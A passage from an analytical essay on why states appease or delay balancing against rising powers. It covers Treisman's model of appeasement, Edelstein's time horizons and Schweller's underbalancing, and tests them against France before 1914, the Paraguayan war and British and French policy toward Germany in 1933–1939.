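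In the earlier example, losing the pass might raise the cost of a later war from 130 to 200. Brill would then need to be more than 55 per cent sure, instead of 31 per cent, that Aster's aims were limited. A government can reduce this danger by conceding things that matter to the rising power's pride or trade but would be of little use in a war.

### Giving way to one rival to deter another

Powell's declining state faces one challenger, but most governments face several. Concessions then seem more dangerous, because the other challengers are watching. In 1982 the economists Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, formalised this worry in models of a chain store whose competitors may open shops in its towns. Even if the store loses money on every price war, it fights the early ones so that later competitors will believe it likes to fight. They would stop believing this if it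 gave way even once.

Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, added that fighting uses up soldiers and money. Suppose an empire collects 15 from each of two neighbours, each of which may in turn refuse to pay. A war costs each side 10. A strong empire recovers its 15 by fighting and a weak one recovers nothing. The neighbours think there is a 70 per cent chance that the empire is strong. One war would exhaust even a strong empire so much that it could recover only 7.5 by fighting again.

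A strong empire that fights the first neighbour gains 5. It would then lose 2.5 by fighting the second, which knows this and refuses to pay. If the empire instead gives way to the first neighbour, it keeps its full strength. Refusing would then give the second neighbour a 70 per cent chance of losing 25, an average loss of 17.5, so it pays the 15. The strong empire therefore gets 15 by giving way and 5 by fighting. A weak empire can also give way, and because both kinds do, the second neighbour learns nothing about the empire's strength from the concession.

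This works only within limits. If the neighbours thought the empire less than 60 per cent likely to be strong, the second neighbour would refuse to pay in any case. Treisman accepts that a state should never give way to a challenger that is trying to destroy it in a single round. He also assumes that war weakens the winner, although a conqueror may capture mines and factories that leave it stronger. For some values of the model's parameters, fighting and giving way can both be equilibria, and the outcome then depends on what the challengers expect.

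Treisman's best example of successful appeasement is Britain around 1900. Britain accepted arbitration in a boundary dispute with Venezuela after President Cleveland threatened to resist any British occupation of the disputed land. It later recognised the American right to build a canal across Central America, and essentially accepted the American position on the Alaskan border. Britain needed its forces elsewhere. At its height the Boer War tied down 300,000 British troops in South Africa, and the French and Russian fleets together were almost as large as the Royal Navy. France did not take the Venezuelan retreat as a sign of weakness, or at least did not gain from it. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in the Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down.

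Spain under Philip IV, by contrast, fought for the monarchy's reputation in Bohemia, the Netherlands and Italy because its ministers believed that losing any one possession would bring down the rest. While Spain was fighting over the succession in Mantua, funds for its army in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured a Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630.

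Treisman says that these cases illustrate his argument rather than test it. Fashoda was a single confrontation, and only the Venezuelan retreat came before it. France may have withdrawn simply because the Royal Navy was stronger than its own. The Dutch had let their truce with Spain lapse in 1621 and might have attacked whatever happened in Italy. Still, the Spanish figures fit the trade-off closely. The British concessions worked partly because the United States wanted little from Britain outside the Western Hemisphere, although it later became far more powerful than Germany.

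### Does giving way invite more demands?

Critics of appeasement say that a riser that meets no resistance learns to expect none. If they are right, the concession makes Aster more likely to attack even though it adds nothing to Aster's army. Treisman replies that observers should draw such conclusions only when the situations are similar. A state that abandons an unimportant outpost gives little reason to think it would abandon its capital. He finds Margaret Thatcher's worry that losing the Falklands might encourage challenges in Gibraltar and Belize fairly reasonable, because the stakes were similar. He is less persuaded by Ronald Reagan's claim that failure in Nicaragua would destroy American credibility everywhere.

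Treisman reports that scholars had found only sketchy evidence for the critics' claim that others judge a state irresolute when it fails to fight. After the United States withdrew from Lebanon in the 1980s, Soviet leaders did not conclude that it lacked resolve. Osama bin Laden, however, did cite the withdrawal as a sign of American softness. In a speech a few months before he invaded Kuwait, Saddam Hussein mentioned the bombing that had preceded the withdrawal. If he inferred that the United States would not fight for Kuwait, he was wrong. Later statistical work gives the critics more support. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges.

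Both bodies of evidence are consistent with Treisman's distinction, but it is little reassurance to a state facing a single rising power that keeps making demands. Aster's demands for the province and the port come from the same government, over similar stakes, within a few years. These are the conditions under which Aster has most reason to expect Brill to behave as it did before. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the series of concessions in Powell's model than to Britain's choice to settle with the United States and stand firm against France.

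### Short planning horizons

David Edelstein's book *Over the Horizon* (2017) starts from the observation that established powers seldom attack rising ones while they still can. This is surprising if rising powers cannot promise restraint. In an interview for Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), Edelstein says he found a lot of cooperation between rising and declining powers, especially early in their relationships. His cases include Germany under Bismarck, the United States as it overtook Britain, the Weimar Republic, and the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War.

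His explanation is that leaders differ in how far ahead they plan. Leaders who care mostly about the next few years will accept a rising power's trade, or its help against a more immediate enemy, and leave the distant danger to their successors. The rising power gains from being patient, because it can use the same trade to grow without alarming anyone and ask for more later. Both sides may be content with this arrangement for years, though it slowly shifts power toward the riser.

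Discounting the future changes Brill's decision in the earlier example. Suppose the later war is ten years away and its government values each year at 95 per cent of the one before. It then counts a loss of 130 as about 78, and conceding looks better than fighting now even if Aster is certain to attack. A prime minister who expects to leave office in four years may not count the later war at all.

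It is hard to establish what a leader's time horizon was. The Modern War Institute's review, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, finds the argument convincing but objects that Edelstein gives readers no way to measure horizons. If the only sign of a short horizon is that a government cooperated with a rising power, the horizon cannot explain the cooperation. Edelstein also leaves open whether horizons belong to states or to individual leaders. Uncertainty can lead to cooperation too, because a patient government may trade with a rising power that it thinks will probably prove harmless. Britain's treatment of the United States fits Edelstein's account and Treisman's equally well, so it cannot show which is right.

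### Telling reasoned waiting from failure

A sensible gamble can fail, so the best guide to whether a government was right to wait is what it did before the outcome was known. If ministers were weighing the rising power's aims, their papers should contain an estimate of those aims and some idea of what would change it. In the port example, a third demand can only mean that Aster wants everything. A government that gives way again after that needs another reason, such as time to rearm. If it keeps redefining what would count as proof of unlimited aims, it has stopped learning from what the rising power does.

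A claim to be buying time is easier to check, at least roughly. Arms orders, factory capacity and new alliances should show that the threatened state is catching up with the rising power, or at least that it could inflict heavier losses on an attacker. Large arms spending is not enough if the rising power is gaining strength faster. If the government conceded in order to free forces for use elsewhere, as in Treisman's argument, those forces should have gone where the danger was greater. A government's case is also weaker if it gave up a fortress or a pass when it could have offered something of less military value.

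Timing can help show whether a government waited because its leaders were focused on the short term. Suppose a cabinet's own advisers forecast that resisting a rising power will become much harder, but it still postpones every burden of resistance until after the next election. If policy hardens when new evidence about the rising power arrives, uncertainty was probably part of the reason for waiting. If it hardens only when a new leader takes office, with the evidence unchanged, the old leader's short-term focus or private judgement more likely explains the delay.

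Buck-passing depends on expecting another state to resist, though from outside it may look like patience. Staff talks, letters between allies and war plans can show whether ministers expected this, and whether they had asked the other state to do it. If two neighbours each planned on the other holding the front, better knowledge of the rising power's aims would not have solved the problem.

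## How domestic division slows a response

Governments need the support of legislators, taxpayers and conscripts, and leaders who distrust one another may respond late even if they all see the danger. Game-theory models of waiting and bargaining leave this out because they treat each threatened state as a single player that weighs its options and picks a policy. Schweller, a neoclassical realist, built his theory of underbalancing on these domestic obstacles. Neoclassical realists accept that the distribution of power puts pressure on states but look to domestic politics to explain how each state responds.

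### Willingness and ability

Two of Schweller's four variables mainly affect a state's willingness to balance. Elite consensus is how far the people who shape policy agree that a threat exists, and on how serious it is and what to do about it. Elite cohesion is how well the leadership holds together despite differences of party, religion or ideology and rivalry between government departments. A country can have consensus without cohesion. Rival leaders may agree that a neighbour is dangerous and still block each other's plans, because whoever runs the rearmament programme will gain power at home.

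The other two mainly affect the ability to raise money and troops. Social cohesion is how strongly people are attached to their country compared with their class or ethnic group. Government or regime vulnerability is the risk that leaders will lose office or that the whole system of government will fall. A ruler who fears revolution may not dare to raise taxes or build an army that could turn against him.

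In the invented case of Aster, Brill and Corda, willingness determines when the allies start to arm and ability determines how fast. Suppose unrest at home limits Brill and Corda to adding 1 unit a year each instead of 2. If they start at once, their alliance stays 2 units ahead of Aster. If they start two years late, it falls 2 units behind and never catches up, whereas at 2 units a year each they would overtake Aster by year 4 despite the same delay. Deciding late does the most harm to states that are weak at home, which in Schweller's theory are also more likely to decide late.

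According to R. McKay Stangler's (2012) review of the book for E-International Relations, Schweller argues that democracies tend to balance more slowly because they have several "veto players", people or parties whose agreement a policy needs. Suppose each leader in Brill has an even chance every year of becoming convinced that Aster is dangerous, and then stays convinced. Convincing a single leader takes two years on average. If three leaders must all agree, the average is 3.1 years, and with five it is 3.8.

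The same rule protects Brill from false alarms. If each leader has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless neighbour for a dangerous one, a single ruler will arm needlessly 10 per cent of the time, and three leaders who must all agree will do so only 0.1 per cent of the time. Both calculations assume that the leaders decide independently. Leaders who read the same intelligence reports will tend to be right or wrong together, so requiring all of them to agree adds less delay and gives less protection.

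Agreement also depends on how the rising power behaves. According to Stangler, Schweller considers a revolutionary state that avoids risks, such as Maoist China, the most dangerous kind. He considers a state with limited aims that takes risks, such as Khrushchev's Soviet Union, the most manageable. This may be partly because a cautious revolutionary state causes few crises, so people who think it harmless see little evidence that they are wrong.

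Schweller combines the four variables into five causal schemes, in which one weakness leads to another and finally to a poor response. In the third, social fragmentation and a vulnerable regime together threaten to break up the state, and leaders trying to hold it together can do little about a foreign danger. His cases include other routes to underbalancing. Factions may refuse to fund an army that could help their rivals, as in France before 1898. Class conflict may produce weak governments that cannot settle on a policy, as he argues happened in France between the world wars. Even leaders who agree with one another may underbalance, as in his account of interwar Britain, where they put stability at home ahead of security abroad.

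### France from 1877 to 1913

After Germany defeated France and took Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, few French leaders doubted that Germany was dangerous. This makes the following decades a useful test, because doubts about the threat are less likely to explain a weak response.

According to Schweller's account, as summarised by Herrington, the French elite was split until 1898 into at least six groups, including royalists and republicans, Catholic clerics and anticlericals, and supporters and opponents of colonial expansion. Republicans and anticlericals resisted higher military spending because they feared it would help the Church and the royalists regain power. After 1898 the Church and the royalists lost their influence over the elite. Colonial expansion also slowed and the economy grew rapidly, so governments could raise more resources without endangering the republic. Schweller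 finds that France then balanced against Germany more prudently.

The broad change fits his theory. The best evidence is the republicans' reason for holding back, which had nothing to do with Germany. If they had merely doubted the threat, or hoped that Russia would resist it for them, they would not have worried about what royalist officers might do with a larger army.

The dates fit this explanation less well. France completed its alliance with Russia, probably its most important step against Germany before the war, in 1894, in the middle of the divided period. A few ministers and generals could negotiate a secret treaty without asking parliament for money, so division may delay rearmament more than it delays alliances. In 1905, well after the supposed turning point, France cut compulsory military service from three years to two, though it also ended many exemptions. It restored the third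 year only in 1913, and its support for Russia became firmer only after the Moroccan crisis of 1911.

Schweller can identify the factions and the decline of the royalists without looking at French policy towards Germany, so his measure of elite cohesion is fairly independent of the policy it is meant to explain. But the French economy improved over the same years, and even a divided government can spend more when its revenue is growing. Comparing France before and after 1898 therefore cannot separate the effects of unity from those of wealth.

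### The War of the Triple Alliance

In Schweller's South American case, a united Paraguay faced Brazil and Argentina, which were both internally divided. His theory predicts that the divided states will respond weakly, and that their weakness will tempt the united state to expand.

According to Diego Abente's *The War of the Triple Alliance*, Brazil openly supported a revolt against Uruguay's government in 1864, and Argentina supported it tacitly. Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, warned on 30 August that he would treat a Brazilian occupation of Uruguayan territory as a cause for war. Brazil began landing troops in October, and Paraguay seized a Brazilian merchant ship in November. López then asked to send his army through Argentina, but Argentina refused, saying it wished to stay neutral. He declared war on Argentina on 18 March 1865 and captured the city of Corrientes. By then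 the rebels had won in Uruguay, which signed an alliance with Brazil and Argentina on 1 May.

Abente also compiled figures for the four countries' strength around 1860. His index of power combines trade, government revenue, armed forces, territory and population.

| Country | Population | Government revenue | Armed forces | Share of regional power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | 0.4 million | £0.3 million | 57,000 | 14% |
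| Argentina | 1.7 million | £1.7 million | 30,000 | 18% |
| Brazil | 9.1 million | £4.4 million | 119,000 | 58% |
| Uruguay | 0.25 million | £0.9 million | 5,000 | 10% |

Herrington reports Schweller's claim that even the combined forces of the three allies could not match Paraguay's. That is true only without the Brazilian national guard. Abente includes half of the guard, about 100,000 men, in his figure. Without the guard, the allies had about 54,000 troops against Paraguay's 57,000, though another estimate puts the Paraguayan army at only 38,000.

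Schweller's point about ability is stronger. By Abente's figures, about one in seven Paraguayans was under arms, while Brazil's regular army and marines amounted to about one in 470 Brazilians. Population and wealth alone would very poorly predict the armies each country had ready in 1864.

Paraguay is harder to see as the rising power that its neighbours failed to check. Brazil had more than half the region's power, and López said he was defending the regional balance against it. Abente thinks this claim could have been either a pretext for expansion or a sincere misreading of the situation. Herrington calls Schweller's treatment of the case "somewhat inverted" and thinks Schweller should have focused on how Brazil and Argentina responded.

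Argentina's response also complicates the theory. Buenos Aires and the interior provinces had been two separate states until 1861, and the capital still worried that the provinces would break away. Abente suggests that this division gave Argentine leaders one reason to fear Paraguay, because it might support a secession. Argentina also spent heavily on its military, which took 37 per cent of its revenue in 1864. Abente estimates that this was almost five times what Paraguay spent.

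Argentina joined a formal alliance within about six weeks of Paraguay's attack. The allies kept fighting until López was killed in March 1870, by which time they had destroyed his army and much of Paraguay's population had died. Stangler, who considers this chapter the weakest in the book, notes that Schweller blames López for treating Argentina as though it were still the divided country of 1852–1861. But Schweller also uses Argentina's divisions to explain its earlier weak response. Both could be true if Argentina was uniting quickly, but the theory then needs a yearly measure of cohesion that doesn't depend on how Argentina behaved.

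### Cause or companion

Schweller's theory is hard to prove wrong, although Evan Resnick (2007), reviewing the book in *Perspectives on Politics*, called it insightful and elegantly written. Its four variables can each be high or low, which gives sixteen combinations, and almost every country has some division that a historian can point to afterwards. A slow response in a divided country is therefore weak evidence for the theory. Divided countries that respond promptly and united ones that respond late would test it better.

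Elite consensus is the most problematic explanation because it is so close to the outcome it is meant to explain. If leaders do not agree that a threat exists or that they should resist it, the state's failure to resist is unsurprising. The variable would explain more if scholars measured it before the government acted. They could ask American officials and legislators now how threatening they find China and what signals from Beijing would change their minds, then check whether the answers predict later policy.

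Division and delay may also share a cause. When a rising power's aims are unclear, sensible people will disagree about them and a sensible government may wait, so division and delay can occur together even if neither causes the other. Safety can have the same effect, because a country protected by a sea or a strong ally can argue at little risk. If unclear aims or safety explain the delay, the division should fade once the danger becomes clear and close.

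Politicians also have reason to exaggerate domestic constraints, since "the public would never accept it" is a respectable excuse for leaving the burden to an ally. They may also sincerely misjudge the public. American foreign-policy elites, for instance, have tended to think the public more isolationist than it is. The evidence that division slows a response is strongest when leaders accept that the threat is serious but refuse to act for fear of losing power at home. The French republicans nearly fit this description, but Argentina does not, because its internal divisions made Paraguay seem more threatening.

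Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik made a broader criticism of neoclassical realism in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), arguing that realists who add domestic politics and beliefs to their explanations have little left to distinguish them from rival schools. Some neoclassical realists, including Jeffrey Taliaferro, have replied that a better explanation matters more than keeping a school pure. This is a fair answer if the main aim is to explain why states respond late, but it does not make Schweller's theory easier to test.

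Schweller treats underbalancing as a departure from what a coherent state would do. However, Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that they give strong grounds for doubting that balances of power are the normal condition of international politics. He also found realists increasingly divided over how to define and measure balancing. If cohesive states often fail to balance too, domestic division can explain only part of the pattern.

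### Whether united or authoritarian states respond faster

The fascist states' ability to raise armies in the 1930s does not show that a dictatorship would recognise the danger of another state's expansion sooner than other governments would. A dictator has fewer people to persuade, and Schweller's final chapter treats the fascist state as the best example of a state that can mobilise its people. But the fascist states were mostly threatening others, and they raised their armies for conquest.

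Stalin could have ordered Soviet forces to prepare for a German attack in 1941 without asking anyone's permission, yet the invasion surprised him. Stangler reports Schweller's explanation that leaders who badly want to avoid war tend to read the evidence in ways that make war seem less likely. López also ruled an unusually cohesive country, and Schweller thinks nationalism kept him from seeing that his neighbours were growing more united. Both rulers could decide quickly, but nobody was in a position to correct their mistakes.

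An authoritarian government may also lack the means to act. *State capacity, military modernisation and balancing* (2025) applies the idea of underbalancing to Russia's policy towards the West. After the 2008 war in Georgia, Russian leaders concluded that their forces needed modernising. They rebuilt those forces and tested new weapons in less intense conflicts before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The article treats the invasion as part of a shift from underbalancing to balancing. If that is right, a highly centralised state took fourteen years to respond, largely because it first had to build a capable army. But calling the invasion "balancing" assumes that the West threatened Russia in Ukraine, and without that assumption those years look like preparation for expansion.

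## Britain and France facing Germany, 1933–1939

Nearly all scholars agree that Germany was the expanding power in the 1930s and that Britain and France resisted it late, but they disagree about why. Ministers, generals and diplomats in both countries left unusually full records, so historians can check each explanation against what these officials wrote at the time.

The table lists the main steps of German expansion alongside the British and French responses. The last two columns show military spending as a share of national income.

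| Year | Germany | Britain and France | German spending | British spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Hitler becomes chancellor in January; Germany leaves the League of Nations in October | Britain appoints a committee to find the gaps in its forces | 3% | – |
| 1934 | Rearms in secret | The committee names Germany as the long-term enemy | 6% | – |
| 1935 | Announces an air force and conscription in March | France signs a pact with the Soviet Union; Britain plans a five-year arms programme | 8% | 2% |
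| 1936 | Sends troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March | Neither uses force; France begins a large arms programme in September | 13% | 5% |
| 1937 | Continues to rearm | Neville Chamberlain becomes British prime minister in May | 13% | 7% |
| 1938 | Annexes Austria in March and the Sudetenland, the German-speaking edge of Czechoslovakia, in October | Both accept the loss of the Sudetenland at Munich in September | 17% | 8% |
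| 1939 | Occupies Prague in March and invades Poland in September | Both guarantee Poland in the spring and declare war on 3 September | 23% | 22% |

History Learning Site (2012) gives British and German military spending as a share of national income from 1935, and *Populo Spring 2019* (2019) has matching German figures that go back to 1933. In 1938 Britain spent the same share as Germany had in 1935. The nearly equal shares in 1939 are misleading because Britain was at war for the last four months of that year and had the smaller economy.

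Britain did rearm. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, spending on the armed services rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39, the largest peacetime increase in British economic history.

French and Soviet spending is harder to compare with these figures, partly because the Soviet government grossly understated its defence budget in the early 1930s. For 1937 alone, Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) gives 26.4 per cent for the Soviet Union, 23.5 for Germany, 9.1 for France and 5.7 for the British Empire. His German figure is nearly twice the one in the table, so the two series evidently measure different things. On his figures, France spent a larger share than Britain but a far smaller share than Germany.

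Most of Britain's delay came after it had recognised the German threat. In February 1934, about a year after Hitler took office, a committee of service chiefs and officials called Germany the "ultimate potential enemy" and proposed to repair the worst gaps in Britain's defences in about five years. Ministers took longer to decide on the plan. Led by Chamberlain, then in charge of the Treasury, they cut the army's part by about half and put more into air defence. Production took longer still. The Air Ministry ordered 310 Spitfire fighters in June 1936, and the first squadron received its aircraft in August 1938.

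### Waiting for an ally to go first

When German troops entered the Rhineland, the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, told the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, that this was Britain's chance to take the lead against Germany, but Baldwin declined. According to Christensen and Snyder, Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that Britain and France also chose defensive military strategies in order to pass the burden of fighting Germany to their allies.

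France had fortified its German border with the Maginot Line but left the invasion route through Belgium open. Its leaders thought that if they extended the line to the sea, Britain could shelter behind it without sending an army. The British war secretary, Leslie Hore-Belisha, recognised this too and argued that Britain should announce that it would send no army to the continent under any circumstances, because France would then stop hoping for one and finish the line.

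If France was passing the buck to Britain, its willingness to fight should have depended more on British promises than on the military odds. Christensen and Snyder's comparison of 1938 and 1939 fits this prediction well. In September 1938 Germany needed most of its army to overcome Czechoslovakia's thirty-four divisions and its border fortifications. That would have left eight German divisions in the west, behind defences that were 5 per cent complete, to face a French force about seven times as large. Yet France backed down. A year later Germany had thirty-five divisions in the west and had increased its bunkers there from 517 to 11,283, but France declared war. By then Britain had guaranteed Poland and decided to enlarge its army, so the French could expect substantial British help about six months after the fighting started.

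French ministers had also learned more about Hitler by then, which might explain the change instead. But their generals had long believed that France would lose a long war against Germany alone and win one beside a fully mobilised Britain. A British army improved those odds in a way that better evidence about Hitler's aims did not.

The French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, also changed his estimates to suit his audience. During the Munich crisis he warned French politicians that an attack on the German defences would be a "modernized Somme", after one of the bloodiest battles of the First World War. He told Chamberlain, however, that a joint attack was sure to succeed. Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, guessed that the French meant to make a token attack to bring Britain in, then wait behind the Maginot Line for a British army to arrive. If so, French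 pessimism about attacking was partly an excuse, which makes it more plausible that France was passing the buck but weakens the claim that beliefs about offence and defence caused it to do so.

Stalin also counted on others to fight Germany. In 1938 the Soviet Union promised to help Czechoslovakia if France did. Neutral Poland separated the Soviet and German armies, so most of the early fighting would have been between Germany and France, and Christensen and Snyder think Stalin wanted that. In March 1939 he said that the democracies were stronger than Germany and that he would not pull their chestnuts out of the fire. According to Khrushchev, Stalin was surprised when France collapsed in 1940, and asked his colleagues whether the French and British could not have put up any resistance at all.

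The guarantee to Poland is harder to explain as buck-passing. The French government estimated that Hitler's main goals lay in the east. A government that cared only about avoiding casualties could have stood aside and hoped that he would fight Stalin. Neither French nor British military leaders thought they could save Poland. Christensen and Snyder reply that France took the safer course of sharing the burden with Britain rather than gamble on leaving all of it to the Soviet Union.

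Britain had its own reasons for the guarantee to Poland. Chamberlain and his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, feared that Poland would make a deal with Germany, and the chiefs of staff feared that France might give up. Even so, Britain planned to contribute as little as it safely could. It sent four divisions to France in the first autumn of the war and had about ten there by May 1940, alongside roughly ninety French divisions. Christensen and Snyder mistakenly give the figure of four for May 1940.

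### Parties, budgets and the missing Soviet alliance

When German troops entered Austria on 12 March 1938, France had no government. One cabinet had resigned two days earlier, and the next took office the day after the invasion. According to Herrington's review for E-IR, Schweller sorts the French leaders of these years into three camps. Optimists thought Hitler was grandstanding. Realists thought only the threat of war would stop him. Pessimists agreed he was dangerous but would have given up eastern Europe to keep the peace in the west.

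These divisions explain French paralysis over Austria better than French policy at Munich and afterwards. France had a fairly stable government when it retreated in 1938. Édouard Daladier, who was prime minister from April 1938 until March 1940, both signed the Munich agreement and declared war over Poland. Nor had bitter divisions prevented France from beginning its large arms programme in 1936 under Léon Blum, a socialist whom much of the right detested.

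British governments had large, secure parliamentary majorities, so Schweller points instead to the priority they gave to stability at home. He argues that the public wanted money for social programmes after the Depression. Peter Trubowitz and Peter Harris make a similar argument in *When states appease*. They find that Chamberlain had strong party and electoral reasons to spend at home but also needed to reduce the German danger, and that concessions to Hitler let him pursue both aims.

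According to the Council on Geostrategy, the British government planned in 1935 to spend £400 million above its normal budget on arms over five years, but the Treasury rationed the money because it feared for the country's finances. There was also a military case for rationing. British planners called economic strength the "fourth arm of defence", and they thought the Allies could win a long war if they avoided losing a short one. On this view, bankrupting the government in 1936 would have destroyed Britain's main advantage.

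Britain abandoned restraint in defence spending after Germany annexed Austria, and its last budget before the war allocated £2 billion to defence over the next five years. Chamberlain was still prime minister and there had been no election, which suggests that the growing danger changed the policy, although the annexation must also have made high spending easier to justify to voters.

Mark Haas, in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), focuses on the failure of Britain and France to ally with the Soviet Union. He argues that leaders find another state more threatening the further its ideology is from their own. The Soviet Union was best placed to force Germany to fight on two fronts, but British Conservatives and much of the French right feared it as the home of communism. The left in both countries was more willing to work with it.

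The French record partly supports his argument. Parliament approved the Soviet pact in February 1936 by 353 votes to 164, with most of the opposition on the right, and no French government turned the pact into a detailed military agreement. In August 1939, weeks before the war, Britain and France sent their military negotiators to the Soviet Union by slow passenger ship. The head of the British delegation arrived without written authority to negotiate.

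There were also practical objections to the alliance. Stalin had killed or imprisoned much of his officer corps since 1937. Chamberlain wrote in March 1939 that he felt "the most profound distrust of Russia" and did not believe it could sustain an effective offensive. Poland refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory, which would have obstructed an alliance however friendly London had been. Churchill pressed for an alliance with Stalin even though he had wanted to strangle Bolshevism in 1919. Christensen and Snyder point out that tsarist Russia had allied with republican France despite an ideological gap almost as wide. Haas's account therefore explains why the western governments negotiated slowly and grudgingly better than it explains why the talks failed.

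### Was Britain buying time?

In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy argue that Britain was buying time because its leaders thought Germany had already gained the upper hand by 1936, expected rearmament to reverse this by the end of the decade, and did not believe concessions would prevent an eventual war.

The military papers support much of this. The committee of 1934 had taken 1939 as its target date. The chiefs of staff insisted that Britain could never fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once. According to HistoryNet, they therefore wanted both rearmament and a serious effort to reduce the number of Britain's possible enemies, and they backed Chamberlain firmly. On 20 September 1938, ten days before the Munich agreement, General Hastings Ismay advised that if war had to come, Britain would do better to fight in six to twelve months than immediately.

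Chamberlain's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the argument that he made concessions at Munich to gain a year to rearm. If that was his aim, he should have used the whole year. The historian Tim Bouverie told History Hit (2019) that Halifax and other ministers urged Chamberlain to speed up rearmament after Munich, and that he refused because he thought he had brought back peace. According to History News Network, "appeasement" at first meant simply bringing peace, and it came to mean shameful concessions only in late 1938 or 1939. The older meaning seems closer to what Chamberlain hoped for.

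Chamberlain moved money from bombers to fighters after Munich. By mid-1939 he thought a German air attack on Britain would probably fail, and Christensen and Snyder argue that this made him less afraid to guarantee Poland. The time was therefore useful to him, whether or not he had made his concessions to gain it. The chiefs of staff could have been trying to gain time while Chamberlain hoped for a settlement, since both aims called for the same concession in September 1938.

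Britain's delay in building up its army is the strongest evidence against a general plan to prepare for war with Germany. The cabinet did not accept until February 1939 that Britain must prepare a substantial army to fight in France, and it announced conscription in April. Armies take years to train, so a government that expected to fight Germany at the end of the decade should have started much earlier, unless it was relying on the French to do most of the land fighting. Britain seems to have been buying time for its own air defence and passing the buck to France for the land war. Together, these two explanations fit the pattern of British spending better than either does alone.

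Adam Tooze, in *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?*, describes Britain's slow response to Germany as a feature of its strategy. Britain relied on a balanced economy and advanced naval and air forces for its long-term security. This strategy eventually put Britain on the winning side, with the United States and the Soviet Union, but it failed to deter Germany between 1936 and 1939.

### Who understood Hitler's aims

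The British ambassador in Berlin, Sir Horace Rumbold, studied *Mein Kampf* and warned London in April 1933 that Hitler's assurances of peace were a way to gain time for rearmament. Sir Robert Vansittart of the Foreign Office gave similar warnings for years. In early 1938 he also wrote that British plans assumed France could hold out without a British expeditionary force and that the war would be long, and he was sure both assumptions would prove false. He was right about France but wrong about the length of the war, which lasted almost six years.

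The warnings were not conclusive, because Hitler's early moves were also consistent with more limited aims. The Rhineland was German territory. Most people in Austria and the Sudetenland spoke German, and many in Britain thought the peace treaties of 1919 had treated Germany harshly. A nationalist who wanted to unite the Germans and then stop would have made much the same demands. The occupation of Prague was hard to explain this way, because it was the first move to bring a mainly non-German population under German rule. Until then, conceding could be the best policy, as in Powell's model.

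There were earlier clues to Hitler's aims. The historian Niall Ferguson notes that Hitler had no interest in overseas colonies, even as bargaining counters. Chamberlain nonetheless explored a colonial settlement in early 1938, and Hitler's lack of interest might have suggested to him that the grievances from 1919 were not Hitler's main concern. German military spending had also grown much faster than modest border changes would seem to require.

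British leaders seem to have paid little attention to Germany's armaments or military doctrine when judging its intentions. Keren Yarhi-Milo's chapter *British Decision Makers’ Perceptions of Nazi Germany’s Intentions* uses archival documents to test which signs shaped the views of Chamberlain and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden. She finds strong evidence that they attended selectively to signs that were vivid or that they personally found credible. She finds fair support for the idea that they judged Germany by its current actions, but only weak support for the idea that they judged it by its armaments or doctrine.

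After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain told his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He had spent only a few hours with Hitler, and the Foreign Office had by then been collecting evidence about him for more than five years.

Although the facts were ambiguous, they do not by themselves excuse the misreading. Policy also sometimes hardened after bad information. In February 1939, before Germany occupied Prague, the British cabinet decided to prepare an army for France after false reports that Germany was about to invade the Netherlands.

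### Whether the delay helped

In March 1936 Germany sent only three battalions west of the Rhine, and France could almost certainly have driven them back. But French generals counted German police and party militias as soldiers and told the government that it could not act without a large mobilisation. British leaders, Ripsman and Levy argue, already believed that the balance favoured Germany. The democracies conceded in 1936 partly because they underestimated their own strength. Nobody can know whether a forced retreat would have brought Hitler down or left an angrier Germany still rearming.

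Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* examines Churchill's claim that the Allies could have stopped Hitler in 1938 and that 1939 was the worst moment to fight. On land, the evidence mostly supports Churchill. Germany gained the year it needed to build its western defences and did not have to fight the Czechoslovak army. In March 1939 it took that army's equipment and the Škoda arms works. Three of the ten armoured divisions that attacked in the west in May 1940 relied heavily on Czech-built tanks. Stalin had offered conditional help in 1938 but signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939.

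Britain's air defence benefited much more from the year. In September 1938 only five of its twenty-nine fighter squadrons had Hurricanes, and radar covered little more than the Thames estuary. When war began, most squadrons had Hurricanes or Spitfires, and radar covered the east coast and much of the south. Without these gains Britain would have been in much greater danger in the summer of 1940.

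Germany could not have bombed Britain in 1938 as it did in 1940, because its bombers would have had to fly from German bases without fighter escorts. Chamberlain greatly overestimated them. Germany gained airfields close to southern England only by conquering France and the Low Countries. Delaying war until 1939 therefore helped Britain survive a danger that war in 1938 might have prevented.

The spending figures also suggest that Britain was not catching up overall. Germany's share exceeded Britain's by 8 percentage points in 1936, 6 in 1937 and 9 in 1938. More than a third of Germany's military spending from 1933 to 1939 came in the final year, part of it after the war had begun. Spending is only a rough guide to strength, because some of this money went on barracks and fortifications and Britain started with a far larger navy.

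Germany could not sustain its rearmament indefinitely, because arms factories and export industries were competing for raw materials and foreign currency. British planners therefore had some reason to believe that Britain could outlast it. But this depended on Germany not seizing the resources it lacked, and each conquest brought it more factories and materials. By 1941, Christensen and Snyder note, Hitler had an industrial base from which he could fight a long war despite the British blockade. Waiting for Germany to run short required the Allies to defend the neighbours it could plunder.

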